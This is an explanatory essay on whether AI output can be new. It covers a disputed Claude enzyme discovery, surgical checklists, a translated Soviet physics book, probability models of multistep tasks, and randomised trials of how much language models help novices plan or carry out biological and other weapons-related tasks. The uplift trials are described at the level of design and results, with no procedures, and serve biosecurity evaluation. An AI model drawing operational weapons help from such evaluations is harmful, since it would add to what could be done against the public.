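The organisers of the First Proof project used problems whose proofs mathematicians had found but never published or put online. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, this guarantees that every problem has a solution and that no model has read it. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems, and 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing solution. Thirty expert referees assessed the 39 submissions without knowing who or what had written them. They also considered whether each argument was new and whether it cited earlier work accurately, which Lean cannot check.

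A correct proof in First Proof is not strictly new, because the person who contributed the problem already knew a proof. The project therefore tests whether a model can reach a result without copying it, while FrontierMath Erdős also tests whether the result is new to everyone. These two questions had different answers in a September 2026 announcement about biology.

### The enzyme announcement

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) reports that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system with only general direction from the company's scientists. They had asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting and little-studied examples of one family of enzymes.

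*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes the search, in which about 950 agents, programs that can plan and carry out tasks, examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in roughly 21 hours. They picked out about 3,500 candidates, then narrowed these to 20. One agent found a stretch of DNA that repeated at regular intervals beside the gene for one enzyme. The pattern resembled one in CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes.

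The enzyme was already known, and Anthropic did not claim otherwise. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that the company thought Claude was the first to recognise the wider system, including the repeats and an additional protein. Claude had searched the literature for earlier descriptions before passing the candidate to human scientists, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*. The scientists then ran laboratory tests. They also re-examined data that other researchers had published in 2022 for a different purpose, as Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) explains. They still did not know what the system does, and other scientists had not yet reviewed their paper.

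According to Anthropic, nobody had published a description of the pattern, so Claude could not have repeated one. The DNA repeats were in public databases, but people publish far more sequences than anyone has examined closely. Published data can therefore contain patterns that nobody has noticed, which weakens the claim that a model trained on published material can only repeat what people know.

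A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim. He said his group had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the group's work (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). He said he had first identified the enzymes in 2022, and his group had analysed the same 2022 data that Anthropic later used (The Insider, *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*). He had also uploaded drafts of his thesis to Claude. The group had not published its results.

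Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them. The lack of an earlier publication does not conflict with Mestre's account, which concerns unpublished work. If he is right about what his group had found, the discovery was not new in the strict epistemic sense, however Claude made it, because other people already knew. It may still have been absent from public sources.

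Mestre did not claim to have proof of copying. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, from Scripps News, quotes an email to CNN in which he offered two explanations. Either information about his work had become part of the model's training, or Anthropic's scientists had used more prior knowledge and given more direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. He thought the second more plausible. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists.

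elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* goes further and states that Mestre's private drafts were the only way the model could have had this information. That does not follow, because the DNA sequences were public and a search of them could have turned up the same pattern. Separate groups often arrive at the same finding, as Finkelstein also noted. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that a team at Stanford University had independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

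A literature search cannot show which of these explanations is right, because all of them are consistent with the finding being unpublished. An outsider would need the full instructions and the agents' transcripts to see how much the scientists had directed the search. To rule out the use of Mestre's drafts, the outsider would also need to inspect the training data, which only Anthropic can provide. Epoch's mathematical test comes closer to meeting these requirements, because Epoch set the instructions itself, disconnected the models from the internet and published some of the transcripts. But Epoch still had to rely on the developers for the dates of the training data.

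### Searching with the answer in hand

Nobody makes checks like these for an ordinary conversation with a chatbot. Google responded to the worrying Gemini exchanges by saying that its biologists had found the information publicly available. That response relied on a literature search done afterward, as in the Erdős case. The search can show that an answer was not new in the strict epistemic sense only if the biologists found the whole answer and not just its separate parts, and Google did not say which they had found.

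Such a search is also much easier for someone who already has the answer. Bloom could confirm that a paper solved a problem once GPT-5 had given him the reference, just as anyone can check that 83 and 97 are factors of 8051 by multiplying them. A biologist who has a chatbot's answer knows which terms to look up and can tell when a source matches. The person who asked the question may not have been able to do either. A specialist who finds the source afterwards therefore shows that the information was public, but not that the user could have found it.

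## Can a summary, a translation or a better order change what people can do?

A summary, a translation or a better order can let people do things they could not do before, even if it adds no new facts. How much it helps depends on what was holding them back. A text can remove an obstacle such as a foreign language or a forgotten step, but people disagree about how far it can replace practical skill.

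### A checklist for surgeons

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidelines for safe surgery and a 19-item checklist based on them. The surgical team goes through the checklist aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Among other things, they confirm who the patient is, whether the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour, and whether all the sponges are accounted for. The checklist summarizes the long guidelines on one page and rearranges them in the order the team needs them.

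In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London, New Delhi and rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patient died in hospital | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Patient had a major complication or died | 11.0% | 7.0% |
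| Staff took all six safety measures that the researchers tracked | 34.2% | 56.7% |
| Staff gave antibiotics at the right time, if the patient needed them | 56% | 83% |

All eight hospitals had antibiotics before the study but used them inconsistently. The checklist contained no new medical knowledge about antibiotics, yet more patients received them on time.

But the hospitals did more than adopt a checklist. The researchers told each hospital where its care fell short, and local teams introduced the checklist with lectures, written materials or direct guidance. Three hospitals changed where staff gave antibiotics, because delays were common on the wards. Some of the practices, such as marking the site of the operation and confirming it aloud, were also new to most of the hospitals, though not to medicine.

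It is unclear which of these changes helped. At one hospital, staff took all six safety measures for 94% of patients both before and after, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better communication within the team could explain this, but so could chance. Staff may also have worked better because they knew someone was studying them (the Hawthorne effect). The improvement did not depend on whether an observer was in the operating room, but Haynes and colleagues could not rule out the effect.

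The results were much less impressive in Ontario, where the provincial government required hospitals to report publicly on their checklist use from July 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after checklists were introduced at 101 hospitals, covering more than 215,000 operations. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither difference was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, so the checklists may have saved some lives, but a reduction as large as in the WHO study is unlikely.

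One possible explanation is that staff did not really use the checklists. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using them in 99% or 100% of operations, a rate that Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health considered unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Ontario also did not require formal team training.

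The earlier studies may also have overestimated the benefit. Hospitals that improve are more likely to publish their results, and Urbach and colleagues pointed out that no randomised trial had yet shown a surgical checklist to work. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, found mixed results.

The evidence that a checklist can change what staff do is therefore stronger than the evidence that it saves lives. If poor use explains the Ontario result, nearly the same text can have a large effect in one hospital and almost none in another, depending on whether staff read it aloud together or tick the boxes afterwards.

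### A Soviet book in California

In 1962 a Moscow publisher issued Pyotr Ufimtsev's *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, a book on calculating how radio waves scatter from objects with edges. The Soviet authorities had let Ufimtsev publish his research because they saw no significant military or economic value in it. In 1971 a division of the US Air Force produced an English translation, whose cover sheet marks it as unclassified.

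Denys Overholser, an engineer at Lockheed's Skunk Works design group, came across the translation in the mid-1970s, according to Lockheed Martin's *Denys Overholser* (2026). He realised that the theory could help predict how visible an aircraft would be to radar. Lockheed used the theory in designing the F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft.

Ben Rich, who ran Skunk Works, called this "the Rosetta Stone breakthrough for stealth technology" in his memoir, quoted in *History of Stealth Aircraft* (Greenspun, 2016). The memoir is not reliable on every detail. It dates the Soviet publication to 1966, as The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth* reports, but the translation's cover sheet gives 1962.

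The translation let engineers who could not read Russian use Ufimtsev's theory about radio waves. It was new to them in the practical sense, even though it added nothing to what he had written.

But translation alone was not enough. The book had been available in English for several years before Overholser read it, and Rich describes the crucial idea as lying "deep inside a long, dense technical paper". Soviet engineers had been able to read the original since 1962, yet the Americans built the first stealth aircraft. Overholser also had to connect the theory with aircraft design, much as Don Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's disease. That connection may have been new in the epistemic sense, even though the theory was public.

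Nobody can say what Lockheed would have done without the translation. CSET's *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* describes several promising lines of research, including one on materials that absorb radar waves. Lockheed's engineers might have worked out an equivalent theory themselves, but probably more slowly. If the translation saved them that work, it was new in the practical sense.

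### Ten steps to restore a radio

A simple model shows how a better text can affect a long task. Suppose a beginner wants to restore a 1950s radio. The circuit diagram is in a service manual, a list of substitute parts is in an old catalogue, and the tuning instructions are in a German magazine. The job has ten steps, and the radio will work only if the beginner gets all of them right.

Using these sources, the beginner has a 0.8 chance of getting each step right. A chatbot then translates the magazine, leaves out the irrelevant pages and puts the rest in a sensible order. The guide it produces contains only facts from the sources, but it raises the chance at each step to 0.9. These numbers are invented for illustration.

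To get the chance of completing the whole job, multiply the chances of success at each of the ten steps. The result is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, with the original sources and 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9%, with the guide. Raising the chance of success at each step from 80% to 90% more than triples the chance of completing the job.

Now suppose one of the ten steps is to rewind a broken coil by hand with very fine wire. The beginner has a 0.05 chance of doing this correctly, whatever they have read. The other nine steps are unchanged.

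| Task | Original sources | Guide | Ratio | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text helps with all ten steps | 10.7% | 34.9% | 3.2 | 24 |
| Text helps with nine steps, and the coil stays at 0.05 | 0.67% | 1.9% | 2.9 | 1.3 |

The guide still almost triples the chance of success, because the difficulty of the coil reduces the chances with and without the guide by the same factor. But among 1,000 beginners, the guide now adds about 13 working radios instead of about 240. Even a guide that made the other nine steps certain could not raise the chance of success above 5%.

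A text can also make a much larger difference if it removes the main obstacle. Suppose the beginner has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at each of nine steps but only a 0.1 chance at the tuning, because the instructions are in German. The chance of completing the job is 3.9%. If a chatbot translates that single page and raises the chance at the tuning step to 0.9 as well, the chance of completing the job rises to 34.9%, nine times as high.

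Reordering independent steps can shorten failed attempts, though it does not change the chance that any one attempt succeeds. Suppose the beginner has the guide, each step takes an evening, and a mistake means starting again with another radio. An attempt takes 6.5 evenings on average if the coil comes last, but 1.3 if it comes first, because most attempts then end on the first evening. In 65 evenings, the beginner can therefore make about 50 attempts instead of about 10, which raises the chance of restoring at least one radio from about 18% to about 62%. This benefit is separate from the effect of order on what a neural network learns during training.

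These calculations assume that the steps are independent, meaning that people who succeed at one step are no more likely than others to succeed at the next. But someone who does well at the first few steps is probably careful or experienced, and so will probably do well at the rest. Suppose half of all beginners get each step right 99% of the time and the other half 61% of the time. The average success rate per step is still 80%, but about 46% of all beginners would complete all ten steps, rather than 10.7%.

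The calculations also allow only one try at each step. If the beginner has enough wire to try the coil 20 times, the chance that at least one try works is 64%. The chance of completing the whole job is then 8.6% with the original sources and 25% with the guide, so the gain is about 16 percentage points rather than 1.3. These figures hold only if the beginner can tell when a coil is faulty and a faulty coil does not damage the radio.

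### Can practical skill be put into words?

The claim that reading cannot help with the coil is only an assumption in the model. The dispute about tacit knowledge, or unwritten know-how, is mainly about whether the same is true of real tasks. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces the idea of tacit knowledge partly to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote that buyers and sellers act on local understanding they often cannot fully express. Michael Polanyi later argued that scientists also rely on know-how they pick up through traditions and practice.

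In RAND's December 2025 paper, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey reject the presumption that making biological weapons requires tacit knowledge. They define tacit knowledge as knowledge that people cannot easily express, so it stops being tacit once someone puts it into words. They think a seemingly single, mysterious skill can be divided into smaller abilities, many of which language models may be able to explain. They want developers to test whether models can guide a user through each one.

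Soldering shows why this is plausible. Beginners often make bad joints because they melt the solder on the iron and let it drip onto a cold wire. If someone tells them to heat the wire and touch the solder to it, their next joint will probably be better. An experienced restorer may do this without thinking and never mention it, but it takes only a sentence to explain.

However, the definition does not determine how much of a skill is tacit. If knowledge stops being tacit once someone expresses it, everything a chatbot explains is explicit by definition, but there may still be a lot it cannot explain. A person can also understand an explanation but be unable to follow it, for example if they know that the wire should be hot but lack a steady hand.

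Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that tacit knowledge remains one of the main obstacles. She objects to treating it as a set of tips that could be written down. Some of it is personal, and people may not realise that one of their habits is essential to their success. Some is spread across a team whose members each have only part of it, and some depends on how an organisation arranges its work.

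One of her historical examples is a Soviet weapons plant that had samples and extensive written procedures from the institute that designed the weapon. The plant still needed five years to produce it. Scientists from the institute had to work alongside the plant's staff, who then spent another three years adapting the procedure to their equipment and conditions.

This is good evidence that documents were not enough, even for trained staff. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because the visiting scientists, like chatbots but unlike documents, could answer questions. But the scientists could also watch the staff at work and show them what to do. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that a chatbot's advice may contain serious errors that a novice cannot recognise, and that even correct instructions have to be adapted to local conditions.

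She accepts that people can make some tacit knowledge explicit when they work side by side and talk. She therefore disagrees with Brent and McKelvey partly about how much knowledge stays tacit, and whether someone could learn it through persistent practice with written advice. In the radio example, advice that raised the chance of winding the coil correctly from 5% to 20% would raise the overall chance of success with the guide from 1.9% to 7.7%.

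They also emphasise different parts of the problem. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that most assessments cover only the early stages of a weapons programme and leave out the skills needed in later stages. If the radio had a second manual step with a 5% chance of success, the guide would raise the overall chance only from about 0.04% to 0.11%. An assessment without this step would greatly overestimate how many more radios people would build with the guide.

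In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares laboratory work to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching others and by making many mistakes under supervision. She considers tacit knowledge a barrier today but not a permanent one, because automated laboratories may eventually take over work that now depends on manual skill. A reader who said they had worked in a laboratory replied that she had slightly exaggerated the problem, and that most of the tasks she described required only basic coordination and first-year college training. An anonymous comment is not strong evidence, but it suggests that people with practical experience also disagree about how hard the work is.

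### Scattered pieces of know-how

Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, came to a different explanation of why some knowledge seems tacit after a language model outscored most expert virologists on SecureBio's test of practical troubleshooting. He told Transformer that people may call such knowledge tacit because they are "unable to hold all these disparate pieces of information" without years of experience to connect them to.

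Radio repair could work the same way. An experienced restorer hears a hum that fades as the radio warms up and suspects a particular part, perhaps by what she considers instinct. Hundreds of people may have described similar faults in repair forums, each mentioning one radio and one remedy. A language model trained on the forums could combine these reports into a rule that no single post states. If so, some of what people call tacit knowledge is a synthesis that nobody has written down.

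Götting's explanation probably applies better to diagnosis than to manual work. A written test can include only problems that someone can describe in writing, so a model's success on it does not show that the rest of a skill is also information. Forum posts may help a beginner work out why a coil failed, but the beginner still has to wind the next one by hand.

### Does writing down know-how create new information?

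Suppose the restorer writes a page explaining how she identifies the faulty part from the hum, and no earlier text contains the rule or enough evidence to infer it. The page is new in the information-theoretic sense, because it reduces uncertainty about radios further than all the earlier public sources could. She gained this information by listening to radios for forty years, so writing the page made it public but did not create it.

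If a chatbot worked out the same rule from forum posts, its page would not be new in this sense. The posts together would already contain all the rule's information about radios, so the data processing inequality would apply. The two pages might be identical, so a reader could not tell from them which came from experience and which from other texts.

It is harder to say whether the restorer's page is new in the epistemic sense. Philosophers distinguish knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. The restorer knew how to find the faulty part, but she may never have known that a particular hum indicates a particular fault. If neither she nor anyone else knew this, she learned something new by putting her skill into words. She should still test the rule on a few radios, because people often describe their own skills incorrectly.

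Someone could interview every member of a team about their know-how and combine the answers into a procedure that no member could have given alone. If the procedure works, it may be new in the strict epistemic sense, like the conclusion that follows from the two archivists' documents. But if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, the interviews would miss habits the members don't know they have. An interviewer who also filmed them at work might notice these habits, but that would be a new observation, not just a rearrangement of what they had said.

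Whether such a page is new in the practical sense depends on the reader. Someone who has repaired a few radios may recognise the hum the restorer describes and know at once which part to replace, but a beginner may have to hear several faulty radios before understanding the description.

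## What have experiments on AI uplift measured?

Experiments on AI uplift have measured whether people do better at a task with an AI system than with the internet alone, so they test the practical sense of "new". Their results do not show whether the AI system gave anyone a fact that was missing from public sources.

### What a comparison with the internet can show

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps beginners bake sourdough. They recruit 200 beginners and toss a coin to assign each one to a group. One group gets the internet and a chatbot, and the control group gets only the internet. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be about equally skilled, patient and well equipped. If clearly more people in the chatbot group bake a decent loaf, the chatbot is the most likely reason. This design is called a randomised controlled trial.

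The researchers don't need to know where the chatbot's advice came from. The uplift is the same even if every sentence of the advice was also on a baking website. The chatbot might also pass on a trick that no baker has ever published and produce no uplift, because the beginners keep failing at something else, such as shaping the dough. A trial therefore cannot show whether chatbots only repeat published material, but it can test the conclusion sceptics draw from that claim, that a chatbot adds nothing to what a person can do.

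Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) write in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that language models raise concern partly because they may reduce the time, skill and judgement a non-expert needs to turn scattered information into a plan. The paper measures uplift against public tools, so a model can provide uplift without containing secret information.

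*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. The word also leaves out the study's design and the quantity the researchers estimated. A figure such as "four times" means little until the reader knows who took part, what they were trying to do and what the control group could use.

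### The early trials

In RAND's 2024 red-team study, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest asked teams to plan a biological attack. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary, the researchers randomly assigned 15 teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. They found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups' plans (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least as large as the one observed 64% of the time. But with so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect, and the models dated from the summer of 2023.

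OpenAI published a larger study in January 2024. The forum post *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* quotes its design. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. The researchers randomly assigned people within each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, then gave them written tasks covering the whole process of creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students.

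OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes its result as "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive. The forum post's title makes a stronger claim than the paper does. The result is compatible with no effect, but also with a modest effect that 100 people were too few to confirm.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons*, OpenAI also said that information about biohazards is "relatively easy" to find online without AI. This would help explain a small uplift, since a chatbot adds less for people who can already find most of what they need. But the comparison between the two groups did not test this claim. The group with GPT-4 might equally have scored little better because the model's answers contained mistakes.

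Anthropic reported a much larger effect in 2025. In its trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, either with or without one of the company's models. Gupta and colleagues list scores 2.53 times as high as the control group's with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives 1.82 for Opus 4 and describes this as based on raw protocol scores, so the two Opus 4 figures may come from different scoring methods. Each group had only about eight to ten people, so one or two unusually good or bad plans could have changed either ratio considerably. A plan that scores 2.5 times as high as a very poor one may also still be poor.

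### Novices with long written tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave participants more time and a choice of models. The study used eight sets of biology problems, ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming tasks. Participants had up to an hour and a half for most multiple-choice questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Participants with model access could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, several versions of Claude and others, and compare the models' answers.

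The 57 participants had little or no experience with complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology. These ten worked through the six sets of shorter questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without the models. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program. They typically did one long task each, either with or without the models.

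The odds of a correct answer, meaning the number of right answers per wrong one, were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and a little over 17% with models. Novices with models gave roughly three and a half times as many correct answers but still got most questions wrong.

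Four of the eight sets had scores from experts without AI, and novices with models did better than the experts on three of them. On a test about laboratory work with human pathogens, for example, novices with models scored 41%, experts 31%, and novices with only the internet 10%. On a test of general molecular biology, the experts scored higher, with 33% against 25%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, much less than the novices. An untrained person with a model and plenty of time can therefore outscore a specialist in a hurry, but this doesn't show that the novice has acquired the specialist's knowledge.

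The models often did better without the novices. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49%, about twice the score of the novices using them. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, on which the novices scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. When the models did better alone, participants may have asked them poor questions or rejected good answers. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score better, although 83% of all participants tried to check what the models told them.

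What the novices said helped them does not quite match the measurements. They most often named explanations of concepts as most useful, followed by finding information, and only 12% named catching errors. But the researchers also used language models to classify the written responses, and found that access to AI raised the share containing a major correction by 37 percentage points. They found no significant change in how often participants did their own research. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from catching mistakes rather than supplying facts, but the 37-point estimate is rough, with an interval from about 6 to 67 points.

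On the longest task, the group with models did no better than the control group. It scored 53% and the control group 58%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For this task alone, the researchers had given everyone the key published paper, and they suspect that participants therefore had to understand the right source but not find it. If so, some of the uplift on other tasks came from models leading people to relevant public knowledge, and it disappeared here because the control group already had the main source. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because other problems could also have affected the result. The researchers had not given the paper to the models, some models refused to answer, and part of the instructions was missing by accident.

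### Questions that resist a web search

Search engines helped the control group so little partly because of the questions. Some test writers deliberately choose questions that people cannot answer by searching the web. A well-known example is GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues built in 2023 and described as "Google-proof". It has 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled people from other fields, with full web access, spent more than half an hour per question on average and got 34% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing and 65% for specialists in the subject.

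The Virology Capabilities Test, the SecureBio test of practical troubleshooting that Jasper Götting discussed, is harder to pass by guessing. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and a participant must tick every correct one and no others. Someone ticking at random would get at most about one question in 15 right. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices with the internet scored 5%, which may be little better than guessing, and novices with models scored 28%. The experts scored 22%, although they could look things up.

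Such scores show that a particular group of people did not find the answers in the time they had, but they do not show why. If a quiz asks why an old radio hums, the answer may be on a page that uses words a beginner would never search for, it may follow only from many forum posts read together, or restorers may know it and never have written it down. A chatbot's answer would be new to the beginner in the practical sense in all three cases, but only in the last could it go beyond what public sources contain together.

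If a test has an answer key, its answers cannot be new in the strict epistemic sense, however obscure the subject, because whoever wrote the questions already knew the answers.

A model's success without the internet is evidence that its training material contained the answer, at least indirectly. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the results of 13 openly available models on the 107 questions in a revised version of the virology test that do not need images. The models could not search or use other tools, and the best of them scored 56%, compared with 21% for human experts. Guessing cannot explain that score, so by the data processing inequality, the information must have come from the questions themselves or from what developers put into training. If all of that material was public, the answers were not new in Shannon's information-theoretic sense, though the same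 score can be evidence that they were new in the practical sense.

Questions that are hard to answer by searching online do not stay that way if people publish them. A few participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found the full text of questions from two of the sets online. The researchers asked them not to look at the answers and stopped collecting data early for one of the sets.

Choosing questions on which searchers fail also makes a large ratio more likely. A control group that gets one question in 20 right leaves far more room for improvement than one that gets half right. The 4.16 fairly describes those eight sets of problems, but a chatbot is unlikely to multiply the odds by four on questions that a search engine answers well, such as what an error code on a washing machine means.

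### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such help carries over to manual work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, attempting five tasks that together stood in for producing a virus. The researchers told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and let them try as often as they liked.

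The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Both groups first had four hours of training in using language models. The models ran without the safety filters that might have blocked answers. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The trial's preregistered main measure was whether a person completed the three core tasks. Four people with models did (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The difference was not significant, and the order would have reversed if one more person with a model and one fewer without had finished. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models greatly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

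When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 19% of the control group and 40% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, which left only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore good evidence against an effect as large as the researchers had planned for, but it does little to show that there was no effect.

Other measures suggested a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models finished that task about six days earlier. Four of the tasks were tracked through a total of 22 intermediate steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them.

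Because so few people had finished, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that a person with language models was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value given the statistical model and the data, was 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that the language models helped at all was about 86%. This estimate deserves less weight than the registered result because researchers who choose a method after seeing the data can more easily arrive at a pattern. However, similar methods gave broadly similar overall estimates.

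During the trial, people without the models became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people with the models became less convinced that it had. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, ahead of any single language model. The researchers suggest that demonstrations may convey practical know-how better than text.

### How both results can be right

The two teams used many of the same models, so better AI does not explain why Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect. Chance probably does not explain all of the difference either, because the upper end of Hong and colleagues' interval, 2.62, is below the 3.5-fold increase in correct answers that Zhang and colleagues found on written problems. The comparison is limited, though, because Hong and colleagues counted finished laboratory work instead of correct answers.

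A model can directly supply the right answer to a written question, but a person still has to carry out a laboratory task. If many people in both groups fail because of unsteady technique, as with the hand-wound coil in the radio, better instructions will add few successes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of both trials, similarly concludes that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

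Time and feedback may also have mattered. In the laboratory, people without a model had eight weeks, unlimited attempts and clear signs of failure, so they had many chances to correct mistakes. People answering the written questions had only hours, and usually got no feedback when they were wrong. In the laboratory, a chatbot may have mainly saved time, which would fit the finding that cells were ready six days sooner. If so, a two-week trial could have found a larger difference in success than an eight-week one.

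The models gave useful instructions for growing cells but made frequent mistakes in a task that involved analysing DNA sequences. In that task, people with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Novices may not be able to recognise such mistakes. The review suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. Neither trial tested this, because both recruited only novices.

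A chatbot's answer can therefore be new in the practical sense for one task but not for another, even for the same person. For example, someone who needs a model to answer a question about cells may be able to learn from a video how to grow them.

### A larger planning trial in 2026

Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, published a much larger planning trial, with 527 participants, in July 2026. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the biology part, 49 people planned an attack with an unreleased model from the start. Another 90 at first used only an ordinary search engine, and 45 of these returned for a second day to revise their plans with the model. All had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the subject. Experts then scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

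This design tests separately whether a chatbot helps a beginner write a recipe from scratch and whether it helps her correct one she has already written. It may be better at one than the other. In at least one of the four fields, the researchers found that the model had significant effects in opposite directions on new and revised plans.

The researchers found no material uplift in biology. They counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Smaller improvements, or improvements in only one kind of plan, would not have counted. They found material uplift only in the radiological field. After the company added safeguards to the model, a repeat test no longer found material uplift there.

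Experts also rated the model's instructions as equal to or better than an expert's teaching in 19% of the biology cases. Good instructions evidently did not make the plans materially better than those of people with a search engine. This is a reason for caution about RAND's dialogues with three models, where the evidence of danger was the accuracy of the text.

### What the control group could use

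Search engines now often show AI-written answers above the list of websites. If people in a control group read these answers, the trial compares people who have more help from AI with people who have less, and the measured uplift shrinks. In the baker example, the success rates were 20% without AI and 30% with it. If a fifth of the control group gets the full benefit of AI from answers in its search results, 22% of that group will succeed, and the measured uplift will be 8 percentage points instead of 10.

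Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, on the devices and the network. In a final survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change any conclusion. Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust. They told the control group to use a search setting without AI summaries, and could not rule out that someone had used a chatbot elsewhere. Such cheating would normally have reduced the difference between the groups, so it is unlikely to explain a fourfold effect.

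A control group can also have less help than people would ordinarily have. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging, and allowed people to read forums but not to post on them. Only participants with language models could ask a question, such as why their cells kept dying, and get a reply. This makes the small difference between the groups more surprising.

Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, and no one has found a convincing placebo. People who expect AI to help may work harder with it or give up sooner without it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected their estimate.

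The right baseline depends on the question. To learn whether chatbots add anything to a search engine, researchers need a control group without AI, even if few people still search that way. A company deciding whether to release another model may want to know what it would add to the models people already have. Reflection AI compared its new Beam model with an existing open model, Kimi K3, but used test scores rather than users. On the questions about human pathogens, Beam scored 61% and Kimi K3 scored 60%. This suggests that Beam adds little to what was already available on that subject, but it does not show whether either model helps people more than a search engine does.

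### Substitute tasks and older models

For ethical reasons, nobody can test whether people would succeed in a real attack, so every trial uses a substitute. Experts who score a written plan are predicting what would happen if someone followed it. Gupta and colleagues call this a basic limitation of their study, since nobody carried out the plans. Hong and colleagues observed real laboratory work, but supplied the equipment and materials and divided the process into separate tasks. Completing those tasks does not show that someone could set up a laboratory and do the whole job alone.

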